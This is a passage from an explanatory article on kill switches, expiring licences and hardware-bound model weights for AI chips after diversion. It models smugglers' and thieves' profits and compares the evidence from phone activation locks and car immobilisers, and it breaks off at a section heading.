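# Remote disablement and hardware-bound licences for AI chips and model weights after diversion or resale

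## What these locks are and how to measure what they protect

Remote disablement and hardware-bound licences are ways to make an artificial intelligence (AI) chip or an AI model useless to people who should not have it. A chip with such a lock stops working when its maker or a government sends it a command, or when a digital permission runs out. A model with such a lock runs only on hardware that its developer has approved. Mobile phones have a similar activation lock, which stops a thief from wiping a phone and setting it up again without the registered owner's credentials. Interest in locks for AI chips comes from export control. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* recounts.

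For AI chips, these locks are mostly still proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms for feasibility and placed off-switches and remote disablement among those that still require research, which are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, denies in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its products contain kill switches and argues that they never should. US law does not require them. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act would make chipmakers locate their chips. It would not give anyone the power to switch them off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out,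 although one of its sponsors, the congressman Bill Foster, plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

### Chips, weights and diversion

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data (training), and deployment, in which people use the trained model. Both can take thousands of accelerators in one data centre. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

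Chips and weights need different kinds of protection. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it from a buyer. Trained models, as Sastry and colleagues observe, are easy to share, and one person's use of a copy doesn't limit anyone else's. Stealing weights, unlike stealing a chip, can leave the owner's copy in place.

Diversion is the delivery or resale of a chip to a user or country that its seller or its export licence did not allow. (An export licence is a government's permission to ship goods abroad, and is unrelated to the digital licence that a chip reads.) Much diversion begins with an ordinary purchase. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia,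 and they then go on to China under new labels. A shipment may hold a handful of GPUs or 10,000. Some chips are stolen instead. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* relays an NBC report that thieves have taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment from trucks since June 2026, and that law enforcement officials believe much of it goes to countries under US export controls.

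In a lawful resale, a data-centre operator buys newer accelerators and sells the old ones to a company that the export rules permit to own them. The chip changes owner and perhaps country, as it does in diversion, and only the identity of the buyer differs. A lock that cannot distinguish resale from diversion will either let diverted chips run or shut down chips that were lawfully bought.

### Three kinds of lock

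Remote disablement, or a kill switch, means switching off a device in someone else's hands by sending it a command. The chip works until the command arrives, so a new holder can keep using it by keeping it off any network that could carry the command. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes the full-chip kill switch as the bluntest tool available, because a complete shutdown also disrupts other work that shares the system.

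An expiring licence, by contrast, lets a chip do a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator supplies a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the licence to a temporary password. The scheme is usually called offline licensing because the licence is a small file that can reach the chip without a network connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions satellite links and physically transported storage devices as emergency routes. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy licences before certain functions of a processor will work.

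Remote disablement and expiring licences are worth keeping separate because a chip with a kill switch keeps running when communication breaks down, while a chip with an expiring licence stops. Usage in the literature varies. Ansari counts withholding a licence as a form of remote disablement, and in both cases someone far away decides that a chip should stop.

Hardware-bound weights are model weights encrypted so that only approved hardware receives the keys. *Tessera* (2026) describes one such design, for accelerators outside data centres. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only one particular device can recover it and decrypt the weights. The device does this using a secret stored in fuses on the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The package also includes a fingerprint of the approved application, so that other programs on the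 same device cannot obtain the key.

Nvidia rejects comparing GPU locks to features such as "find my phone", because the phone features are optional software that the user controls. Nvidia is right about control, since a phone's owner holds the credentials that unlock it, whereas a manufacturer or regulator would hold the credentials for a chip and the chip's owner would have to trust them. This is a serious objection to the locks as policy, but it has less bearing on how they affect a thief, who is left with a disabled device in either case.

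### Signing, secure boot and attestation

These locks depend on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret (the private key) while publishing the other (the public key). The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone who has the public key can then check that the signature matches the message and that nobody has altered it, but cannot produce a valid signature for a new message.

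*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an expiring licence that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how much work it permits. The regulator signs the whole licence, and the chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which it already holds. The chip rejects a forged licence because the signature is invalid, a genuine licence for a different chip because the device number is wrong, and a used licence because the serial number is too low.

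None of this helps if the holder of the chip can replace the software that does the checking. The standard defence is secure boot. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls the device) carries the manufacturer's signature, and it does not start if the signature is missing or wrong. Firmware from before the lock existed would still carry a valid signature, so the chip also needs rollback protection. It stores the lowest firmware version number it will accept, and that number can only go up. Petrie cites Nvidia's product brief as evidence that the H100, a data-centre GPU, has both features.

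Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs, which a remote party can verify. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the process for an Nvidia GPU. The GPU produces a report that includes a nonce, a number used only once, so that an old report can't be passed off as new. It signs the report with an attestation key that it generates at start-up. A second key, built into the hardware, identifies the device and authenticates the attestation key, and certificates link both keys to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the chain of certificates and then the signature on the report. If both checks pass, the report comes from a genuine GPU in a known state, but this does not show that the GPU is in the right country or in the right hands.

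Attestation also controls the release of keys. A trusted execution environment is an area that the hardware isolates, so even the host machine's operating system cannot read what happens inside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, and that the weights are then protected on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between chips. However, *CloakLM* (2026) states that the weights are unencrypted inside the GPU's own memory, where access rules keep unauthorised programs out.

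The limit matters because engineers built these components for cloud computing, where the machine sits in a guarded building and the customer wants protection from other customers and from the cloud company's software. After diversion, the adversary owns the machine. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical security of existing trusted execution environments does not address such untrusted operators, and that existing tamper protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips.

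### Deterrence and denial

A lock can serve two aims, deterrence and denial. Deterrence makes diversion unprofitable, so that people who divert chips for money stop doing it. Denial leaves the new holder without working compute or a working model, regardless of who made or lost money on the diversion.

Denial and deterrence need to be measured separately, denial by how many diverted items end up working and deterrence by the lock's effect on the diverter's profit. Even if a lock permanently disables a device, a thief may still profit by selling its components. A lock that skilled attackers open one time in four doesn't achieve complete denial, but it may be enough to ruin the business of a smuggler who pays close to full price for every chip.

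### The measure

Let P be the price of a working item at its destination and A the amount the diverter paid for it. Let S be the salvage value, which is what the locked item sells for as parts. Let u be the chance that an attempt to unlock the item succeeds, and C the cost of an attempt.

The holder of a locked item can sell it for parts and receive S. Alternatively the holder can try to unlock it. If a failed attempt leaves the parts intact, the attempt brings in P with probability u and S with probability 1 − u, at a cost of C. A holder who wants money takes the better option:

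yield = the larger of S and uP + (1 − u)S − C

profit = yield − A

Subtracting S from the second option leaves u(P − S) − C, so an attempt pays when C is below u(P − S). P − S is the value that unlocking adds to the item. A does not appear in this condition because the diverter has already spent it by the time the lock engages. It matters earlier, when the diverter decides whether to enter the business.

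If a failed attempt ruins the parts, an attempt pays only under the stricter condition that C is below uP − S. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that respond to tampering by erasing keys or damaging the chip. Such enclosures increase what an attacker stands to lose with each attempt.

The following illustrative figures set P = 100 and S = 20 for every item, so all amounts are percentages of the price of a working item. The last column adds a weaker lock, which attackers open in a quarter of attempts, each costing 10.

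| Diverter | A | Profit with no lock | Profit when nobody can unlock it (u = 0) | Profit with a weaker lock (u = 0.25, C = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone thief | 5 | 95 | 15 | 25 |
| Smuggler who bought the chip | 60 | 40 | −40 | −30 |
| Cargo thief who stole the chip | 5 | 95 | 15 | 25 |

When u is zero, P drops out and profit is S − A. The smuggler loses 40 because he paid a substantial price for chips that can now be sold only for parts. The phone thief and the cargo thief still gain 15 because they paid almost nothing. The lock has cut their earnings by more than four fifths, and some of them will presumably decide that 15 is not worth the risk of arrest, but theft would lose money only if the parts sold for less than 5. Phones are therefore a poor guide to chips in general, because the phone thief's position is close to the cargo thief's but very different from the smuggler's.

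Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* gives a price of roughly $550,000 for an Nvidia DGX B300 server in the United States and more than $1.1 million on the black market in China. On a scale where P is 100, the purchase therefore accounts for about 50 of the smuggler's 60. The remaining 10 is an assumed allowance for shell companies, false papers and freight. The thief's 5 and the salvage value of 20 are also assumptions. The salvage value deserves the most suspicion because everything in the thieves' rows depends on it.

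The same article reports that even five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that short product lives of around three years could limit the damage from attacks on a lock, because attackers would have to start again with each generation. That argument weakens if old chips keep their value, because P then stays high for years after the sale and attackers have all that time to work on u and C.

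The table is also based on the assumption that buyers know about the lock and pay less because of it. A thief who sells a chip at full price before it locks passes the loss to the buyer. Tom's Hardware reports that the hijackers have overseas buyers ready before they strike. Those buyers would no doubt stop paying full price after one or two deliveries of disabled servers, but the lock would not deter theft until then.

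C depends partly on how many chips the attacker has. Suppose someone must spend 10,000, the price of a hundred working chips in the example, to discover a method that then works cheaply on every chip of the same model. For the owner of ten chips, this adds 1,000 to the cost of unlocking each one, far more than the 80 that unlocking could gain. Spread across 10,000 chips, it adds 1 per chip. A lock may therefore stop a gang with a few pallets but fail against a network that supplies whole data centres, which is why Petrie gives priority to attacks that scale to thousands of chips at low cost. The worst case is the loss of the private key that signs the licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that a thief with this key could generate unlimited valid licences; u would then be close to 1 and C close to zero for every chip that accepts the key. The paper proposes requiring several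 independent signers and giving different batches of chips different keys.

Encrypted weights have no parts to sell, so S is practically zero, and a thief who cannot decrypt them has nothing. But a thief who decrypts them once can copy them any number of times. The average over many attempts is therefore a poor measure of the damage, though it is a sensible one for chips.

The profit calculation does not apply to buyers who are not seeking money, such as a state that may accept a loss to get computing power for its military or its national AI industry. O'Gara and colleagues use the term "openly adversarial" for settings in which attackers spend very large sums and do not care whether anyone finds out. If a state obtains four chips with the weaker lock from the table at 60 each, it spends 240 on the chips and 40 on attempts to unlock them. On average, it ends up with one working chip and recovers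 60 by selling the other three for parts. The working chip has cost 220, more than twice the market price. No smuggler would accept that cost, but a government might. If nobody can open the lock, the same government gets no working chip at any price, even though the prospect of a loss does not deter it, so u is the most important number for buyers of this type.

### Who reports the loss

So far we have considered items that are already locked, but somebody first has to decide to lock them, and here phones and chips differ again. A person whose phone disappears notices within hours and has every reason to report it. Victims of cargo theft also report it, but more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* describes a truck that left Oakland on 29 August and a police report received on 13 September. A kill switch that depended on that report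 would have gone unused for 15 days. The delay would matter less with an expiring licence, since new chips shipped without one would not start.

When chips are smuggled, there may be no victim to report it, because the recorded owner is the company that bought them, and that company may have diverted them. In a recent example from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers with Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. Whoever moved the servers, the case came to light through press reports.

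This kind of silence can make smuggling profitable. If only half of the smuggler's chips lock, he sells those for 20 each and the rest for 100, an average of 60, which is what he paid. If fewer than half lock, he makes money even though the lock is unbreakable. An expiring licence makes the chips somewhat more likely to lock, because the diverter cannot simply keep quiet. Petrie points out that smuggled chips would need false licence applications, which the shell company would have to keep filing for as long as the chips ran.

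## Whether locks on phones reduced theft

The major phone makers have sold phones with activation locks for more than a decade, so police records can show how theft changed after the locks arrived. Thefts fell sharply in several cities within about a year, but how much of that fall the locks caused is much less clear. In London, thefts later rose higher than they had been before the first lock.

### Activation Lock and the laws that followed

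Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 as part of iOS 7, the iPhone's operating system. It requires the owner's Apple ID and password, according to *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015). An owner who recovers a locked phone can use it again, according to *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*. At first iPhone owners had to turn the feature on themselves. PYMNTS notes that Apple made it the default with iOS 8 in September 2014. Samsung and Google added comparable features to some of their products during 2014.

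Apple and its competitors were under political pressure at the time to build kill switches into their phones. Eric Schneiderman, the New York attorney general, George Gascón, the San Francisco district attorney, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, led the Secure Our Smartphones campaign, which began in June 2013. They later published the best-known figures on whether the switches worked.

Two American states then passed laws on phone theft. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, which the governor signed in May 2014, requires every new smartphone made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state to have an anti-theft function or be able to download one, at no cost to the buyer. It does not require anyone to switch the function on. The requirement has the same wording in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025). The act also makes dealers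 in used phones record each seller's identity document, film the seller's face and pay by mailed cheque or electronic transfer. These rules make a stolen phone harder to sell whether or not it has a lock.

California's law is stricter. The State of California's *2017 California Code* (2017) requires a lock that can make a phone's calls, messages and internet access unusable to an unauthorised person, and that survives a factory reset. Sellers who knowingly break the rule risk a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Second-hand sales are exempt, as are models from before 2015 that the maker cannot reasonably re-engineer. The phone must prompt its owner to enable the lock during set-up, but the owner may decline or switch it off later, so the requirement is a little weaker than the default lock that commentators often describe.

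Both requirements apply to phones made from July 2015. They cannot explain the falls in theft that officials announced in February of that year.

### The first figures

The official figures do not quite support the most familiar version of the result, reported by MacRumors, that iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London in the 12 months after Activation Lock appeared. The New York and San Francisco figures cover only robbery, which involves violence or the threat of it, over two calendar years. London's figures cover thefts of all smartphones, which fell by 39% from one year to the next. The 50% is a change in the monthly average, which had more than halved since August 2013 according to the Mayor of London's *London and New York reaffirm their global crime fighting partnership* (2015).

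Separate police data collected by the Wall Street Journal are less favourable to Activation Lock. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* gives the Journal's percentages for three cities, without counts or dates.

| City | Phones | Offence | Period | Starting count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | iPhones | Robbery | January 2013 to December 2014 | Not given | −25% |
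| New York | All mobile phones | Robbery | January 2013 to December 2014 | Not given | −16% |
| San Francisco | iPhones | Robbery | January 2013 to December 2014 | Not given | −40% |
| San Francisco | All mobile phones | Robbery | January 2013 to December 2014 | Not given | −27% |
| London | All smartphones | Theft from the person | Year to September 2014, against the year before | 35,553 | −40% |
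| London | All smartphones | Robbery | Year to September 2014, against the year before | 15,977 | −38% |
| Oakland | iPhones | Theft, type not given | Not given | Not given | −11% |
| Austin | iPhones | Theft, type not given | Not given | Not given | −17% |
| Seattle | iPhones | Theft, type not given | Not given | Not given | +32% |

The American dates alone make the lock's effect hard to isolate. If officials compared 2014 with 2013, the base year already included more than three months with the lock. If they compared the end of the period with its start, eight of the months in between preceded the lock.

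The lack of theft counts matters most for Samsung phones, which had no comparable lock in 2013. A chart published by Schneiderman's office in June 2014 showed Samsung thefts in New York rising as iPhone thefts fell. In San Francisco, Samsung thefts rose 12% and iPhone thefts fell 38%. Some thieves may have switched brands, but Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, objected that the charts showed percentages without the underlying numbers. If a city began with 1,000 iPhone thefts and 200 Samsung thefts, a 38% fall would remove 380 thefts and a 12% rise would add 24. Even if thieves who had given up on iPhones committed all 24, these would offset only about 6% of the fall in iPhone thefts.

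New York City police recorded 8,465 thefts of Apple products in 2013, or 18% of all grand larcenies (MacRumors, 2014). This total counts grand larcenies, which are serious thefts without force, and includes iPads, so it cannot serve as the base for a percentage about iPhone robberies.

The figures for all phones are more useful than those for iPhones because they include robberies in which the thief took a Samsung phone instead of an iPhone. In San Francisco, robberies of all phones fell by 27%, so displacement, the shift of theft from protected goods to unprotected ones, cannot have cancelled the gain. Estimating how much displacement occurred requires the share of robberies that involved iPhones at the start, which the officials did not report. If the share was about two-thirds, robberies of other phones stayed level. If it was 80%, they rose by a quarter, as one would expect if some thieves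 had switched. If it was only half, they fell by 14%, which suggests that something besides Apple's lock contributed to the decline.

### Other explanations for the fall

Officials had no control group to show how many phones thieves would have taken without the lock, so they could not tell how much of the decline it caused. Other makes of phone are a poor control group because any thief who switches from iPhones to Samsungs raises the Samsung count and makes the lock look more effective than it was. The figures above are all raw police counts, and none comes from a peer-reviewed study that estimates the lock's own effect.

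The general decline in crime is too small to explain much of the drop in phone theft. According to the mayor's office, overall crime fell by 2.2% in London and 4.4% in New York in 2014. The rapid rise in phone theft just before the drop is a stronger reason to doubt that locks caused it. Elmer-DeWitt reports 3.1 million smartphone thefts in the United States in 2013, nearly double the 2012 number. Campaigns tend to begin when a problem is at its worst, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes.

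Policing changed too. In London, Operation Ringtone put plain-clothes officers and specialist teams in the transport hubs and music venues where thieves were most active. New York used similar tactics. The Mayor of London credited both the police and the phone makers, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

The timing also makes it seem unlikely that the lock produced all of London's 39% fall. The fall took place in the year to September 2014, and Apple switched the lock on by default only at the very end of that year, so most iPhones were protected only if their owners had turned the lock on. Locked phones may still have made unlocked ones less attractive to steal, because a thief who snatches an iPhone cannot see whether the lock is on. With the illustrative prices used earlier, where a working phone fetches 100 and a locked one 20, a thief who expects half of all iPhones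 to be locked would expect 60 for each. That is a large cut, but a thief who spends only 5 per phone would still make 55.

Gascón said the lock had done less than he hoped in some places because older iPhones were not locked by default, and because thieves might still sell a disabled phone for parts or to someone who believed they could unlock it. This could reasonably explain a small fall in Oakland or Austin, but not the 32% rise in Seattle, where something else must have pushed thefts up. Both sets of figures may also be unrepresentative, because the favourable ones come from three cities whose officials had campaigned for the lock, and the unfavourable ones from a handful that a newspaper chose.

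### Better evidence from cars

The engine immobiliser is a similar lock whose effect has been studied much better. It blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, which prevents hot-wiring. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule as a natural experiment, because whether a car had the device depended on its year of manufacture rather than on how worried its owner was about theft. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

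The Dutch vehicle registry gave the two economists a record of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008. They selected 24 models and calculated a theft rate for each model, at each age, in each calendar year, which came to 3,597 observations. They then estimated an equation of this form:

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + effects for calendar year, age, model and year of manufacture + error

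The coefficient β is the effect of the immobiliser. The other terms remove differences that would distort it. For example, theft might fall for every car in a given year, and newer cars might attract different thieves from older ones. Manufacturers made the device standard at different times between 1995 and 1998, so in some years one model was built with it and another was not. The immobiliser's effect can therefore be separated from that of other changes in car design.

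Cars with immobilisers were 72% less likely to be stolen. To find out whether thieves had switched to older cars without them, van Ours and Vollaard compared the theft rates of those cars before and after protected versions of the same model went on sale. The rate was 26% higher afterwards, though this estimate is not very precise. They subtracted 26 from 72 to get a net reduction of 46%, and concluded that more thefts of older cars had offset a little under a third of the fall. The subtraction gives equal weight to a protected car and an unprotected one, so the effect on the national total depends on how many cars have the device.

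The peer-reviewed version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net reduction of 40%. Preventing one theft required fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each, for a total cost of €1,700, close to the working paper's €1,500. Both sums are small compared with the harm caused by a car theft.

The study's design avoids most of the objections to the phone figures. A police campaign or a general fall in crime would have affected protected and unprotected cars alike, so the calendar-year term would have absorbed the effect. Motorcycle theft was falling throughout the period, so it is doubtful that many car thieves switched to motorcycles. The study gives good reason to believe that a built-in lock can reduce theft substantially, even after allowing for displacement.

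The evidence from cars gives less reason to expect the same percentage for phones. A car thief who could not start the engine usually had no car to sell, unless he stole the key or took the car away on a flatbed truck. A phone thief already has the phone when he discovers the lock, so his earnings depend on what a locked phone is worth.

### London after the locks became common

The phone makers' locks did not keep theft down in London. The city had 35,553 thefts from the person involving a smartphone in the year before Activation Lock and 21,400 in the year after. According to the Mayor of London (2023), there were 38,996 such thefts involving a mobile phone in 2022, and the number rose by a further 27% in the months of 2023 recorded by then. The older figures cover only smartphones and the newer ones cover all mobile phones, but by 2022 this can hardly have made much difference.

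The Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft* reports that thefts fell again in 2025, by 12%, or around 10,000 fewer victims. These figures imply roughly 83,000 thefts in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. The 2025 total is still well above the 51,530 thefts and robberies in the year before the lock, although the police may now count a wider range of offences.

The police attribute the recent fall in phone theft to enforcement. The Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts phone theft by 10,000 offences following year-long crackdown* reports 248 arrests and about 770 recovered phones in four weeks, and describes how officers used drones, electric bikes and live facial recognition. In *Mayor outlines major crackdown on mobile phone theft* (2026), the Mayor of London promises another £4.5 million, part of it for action against shops that sell stolen phones.

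The resale value of stolen phones may explain why theft would rise when nearly every phone has a lock. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, told a conference on phone crime that this value remains significant overseas and that policing alone cannot break up the trade while it does. He threatened to ask the government for legislation if the phone industry did not act. His account fits the earlier table, where the thief's profit on each phone fell from 95 to 15 when nobody could unlock it. As long as some phones have no lock, a thief can look for those. Once all of them have one, he has to accept the lower profit on locked phones or give up phone theft, and a profit of 15 may be enough for him to continue.

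The same calculation may explain why enforcement has worked. Suppose a thief treats the risk of arrest as a loss of 20 for each phone he takes. He would accept that risk to gain 95 from a phone without a lock, but not to gain 15 from a phone with one. The lock therefore makes policing more effective, but thefts can rise quickly if the police turn their attention elsewhere and the risk drops to 10, which is less than the gain of 15.

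Thieves may also have adapted over time. Car immobilisers were reportedly almost impossible to overcome at first, and van Ours and Vollaard say thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable them, which required preparation and technical knowledge. London's 2022 figure came nine years after Activation Lock was introduced. By then, thieves may have learned to unlock phones or found better buyers for locked ones. In either case, a measurement from the first year was unlikely to hold for a decade.

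None of this proves that the locks had stopped working, because theft might have been even higher without them. No one has the comparison needed to tell whether it would have been.

### Locks on only some AI chips

Cars and phones both went through a period when some had locks and others did not. The same would happen with AI chips if one manufacturer adopted a lock before the others, or if only a new generation of chips had it. The immobiliser study can be used to estimate how much protection partial coverage gives.

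Let f be the share of items that have the lock, e the proportion by which the lock reduces theft of those items, and d the share of prevented thefts that move to items without it. If locked and unlocked items were equally attractive to begin with, then

fall in total theft = f × e × (1 − d)

The table uses the Dutch figure of 72% for e and sets d at one third.

| Share with the lock | Fall in total theft | Rise in theft of unlocked items |
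|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 24% | 24% |
| 90% | 43% | 216% |

The last row is an extreme case. With so few unlocked items left, thieves would probably run out of suitable ones, so d would drop and total theft would fall by more than 43%. Experience with cars is consistent with this. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, summarises a Home Office study by Nick Morgan, Oliver Shaw, Andy Feist and Christos Byron that compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. According to his summary, the devices had a limited effect while thieves could turn to older cars, but a pronounced effect once most cars had them.

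For chips, d could be much higher than a third. A street thief takes whatever phone is in someone's hand and cannot tell whether its lock is on, whereas a smuggler orders chips by make and model and would know which ones have a lock. Van Ours and Vollaard note that Dutch car thieves had a similar clue, because they could read a car's age from its number plate and could recognise a model that predated the device. If smugglers could replace every locked chip with an unlocked one, d would be 1, and the lock would not reduce the number of smuggled chips until the unlocked ones ran out.

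If a smuggler replaces each locked chip with an older one that does half the work, the buyer gets only half the computing power. The buyer can make up the difference by ordering twice as many chips, but that takes more freight and electricity and makes detection more likely. The effect of a lock also depends heavily on what the buyer wants the chips for. Within a few years of the European rule, professional car thieves who needed nearly new cars to sell had no unprotected ones left, while joyriders could go on taking old cars until the last ones were scrapped. A laboratory that needs the newest chips for a large training run is in the position of the professional thief. A company that rents out computing power for everyday use of existing models can manage with older hardware or a rival manufacturer's.

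If locks started with next year's chips, the existing unlocked chips would also remain in circulation for years. It takes about 25 years to replace nearly all the cars on the road. Chips wear out or become obsolete sooner, but the rising price of old A100 servers shows that buyers still want the old generation after a new one appears.

California could let phone owners opt out of the lock and still expect most to accept the prompt, because the lock protects them. A shell company that buys AI chips to divert them, however, would decline an optional lock. Only a lock that the buyer cannot refuse would cover those chips, and that again raises Nvidia's objection that owners would not control their own hardware.

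## What happens to phones that stay locked

Stolen phones sell for enough to support a busy trade between London and southern China, where some buyers will even take phones that are still locked to their owners.

### From a London street to Shenzhen

The largest London case so far began in December 2024 with a box of about 1,000 iPhones, bound for Hong Kong, in a warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Almost all were stolen, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK’s largest phone theft crackdown*. Detectives intercepted further parcels, used forensic evidence from the packaging to identify two men, and arrested them in September 2025. Police suspected the network of smuggling up to 40,000 phones to China in twelve months. The network chose Apple products because they earned the most overseas. Street thieves received up to £300 per handset, and some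 phones sold in China for as much as $5,000. Three men pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation* reports that police had recovered more than 10,000 iPhones. The police did not say in either announcement how many phones were locked.

The Financial Times had traced the same route in May 2025, starting from the victims. 9to5Mac's *Many iPhones stolen in the US and Europe end up in one* retells the journey of one iPhone 15 Pro. Two thieves on electric bikes snatched it from Sam Amrani, a London entrepreneur, while he was answering a message. Using Find My, Apple's tracking service, Amrani followed the phone to a back-street repair shop a few miles away and then to several other London addresses. A week later it was in Hong Kong, and soon afterwards it reached the Feiyang Times building in Huaqiangbei,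 the electronics district of Shenzhen.

Hong Kong is a convenient stop because it charges no import taxes. According to MacRumors' *How Stolen iPhones Travel From Western Streets to Chinese Markets*, hundreds of wholesalers in one industrial building there openly advertise phones as "iCloud locked", meaning locked to someone's Apple account. The fourth floor of the Feiyang building specialises in second-hand iPhones from Western countries. Many are lawful trade-ins, which helps sellers claim not to know where the others came from. Traders there admitted that even locked phones have a "market price". People can make money from a locked phone by getting the owner to release it, selling it where the blocks on it do not matter, or taking it apart.

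### Pressing the owner

The easiest way to unlock a stolen phone is to persuade its owner to do it. The owner of a lost iPhone can put it in Lost Mode, which locks it and can display a phone number or email address for an honest finder. The people who end up with stolen phones use the same contact details. MacRumors reports that many victims receive messages from Shenzhen that coax or threaten them into removing the phone from their account.

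In one message that 9to5Mac reproduces, the sender claims to be a recycler who had nothing to do with the theft. He warns that other customers will otherwise buy the phone's circuit board and may hack it, steal the owner's credit card or contact the family. 9to5Mac calls this a bluff, because nobody can get personal data out of a locked phone. But the owner may not know that, and has little to lose by giving in, since the phone is thousands of miles away and an insurer may already have replaced it.

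Sending a few messages costs almost nothing, so an attempt is worthwhile even with a very low chance of success. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a sender who succeeds with one owner in fifty gains an average of 1.6 per phone, or about £16 on a £1,000 phone.

Some senders use deception instead of threats. In written evidence to a House of Commons committee, Apple (2025) mentions phishing, in which a fake message or web page tricks the owner into revealing account details. Apple's main defence is two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as the password and protects over 95% of iCloud accounts. It makes a stolen password less useful, but it cannot help when the owner has decided to comply.

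Stolen Device Protection, a newer feature, has a similar limit. It guards against thieves who watch someone type a passcode and then take the phone. Away from familiar places, a person who wants to change the Apple account password must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass another. Apple recently turned the feature on by default for all users, according to LBC's *Police push for phone companies to be forced to make stolen handsets*. The feature does not protect an owner against a frightening message sent three weeks after the theft.

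### Selling it where the blocks do not reach

Owners can also ask their mobile network to block a stolen phone. Networks recognise a phone by its IMEI, a serial number that belongs to its modem, and they share lists of stolen phones through the GSMA, an industry association. Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's chief technology officer, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that blocking works fairly well in Britain, but that the GSMA scheme covers only about 10% of the world's network operators and is weak in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. The police believe that about 75% of phones stolen in London go abroad. Algeria takes about 28%, and China and Hong Kong together take a similar share.

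An iPhone cannot finish setup without a certificate from an Apple server, and Apple's *Activation Lock security* explains that a locked phone requires the owner's credentials at that point, wherever it is. Moving a phone to Algiers therefore defeats a network block but leaves Activation Lock in place. Export helps most with phones whose owners never turned the lock on or that someone has already unlocked.

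Even so, some buyers abroad want phones that are still locked. A Shenzhen trader told the Financial Times that passcode-locked phones from the United States go to Hong Kong and then on to other regions, including the Middle East. According to heise's *House of stolen iPhones*, specialised companies buy phones that the traders could not unlock and try to crack them. Simon Wingrove, an engineering manager at Google, told MPs that people reuse stolen Android phones despite a comparable lock. He said that all software has bugs, and that Google had strengthened the lock in its latest release and would do so again in the next.

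A stolen phone that still works can sell for more abroad. The National's *Tech giants given police deadline on plan to make stolen phones impossible* (2026) reports that some stolen phones sell overseas for more than they cost new in Britain. LBC says prices are high in China because phones from London lack the restrictions that the Chinese authorities impose.

Since October 2023, the Metropolitan Police have asked Apple and Google to close the gap in network blocking by refusing their online services to any phone whose IMEI the owner has reported stolen. Apple's witness, Gary Davis, worried that impostors would use this to block other people's phones, and said over 1,000 people a month already try to impersonate Apple's customers. The police answered that Vodafone, which blocks stolen phones on its own network, sees no significant abuse and can always reverse a mistake. In its written evidence,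 Apple said it was now considering how to introduce the block. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst at the consultancy S-RM, thought the measure would help but doubted it would transform the problem, because the makers' existing locks already work through their servers.

### Taking it apart

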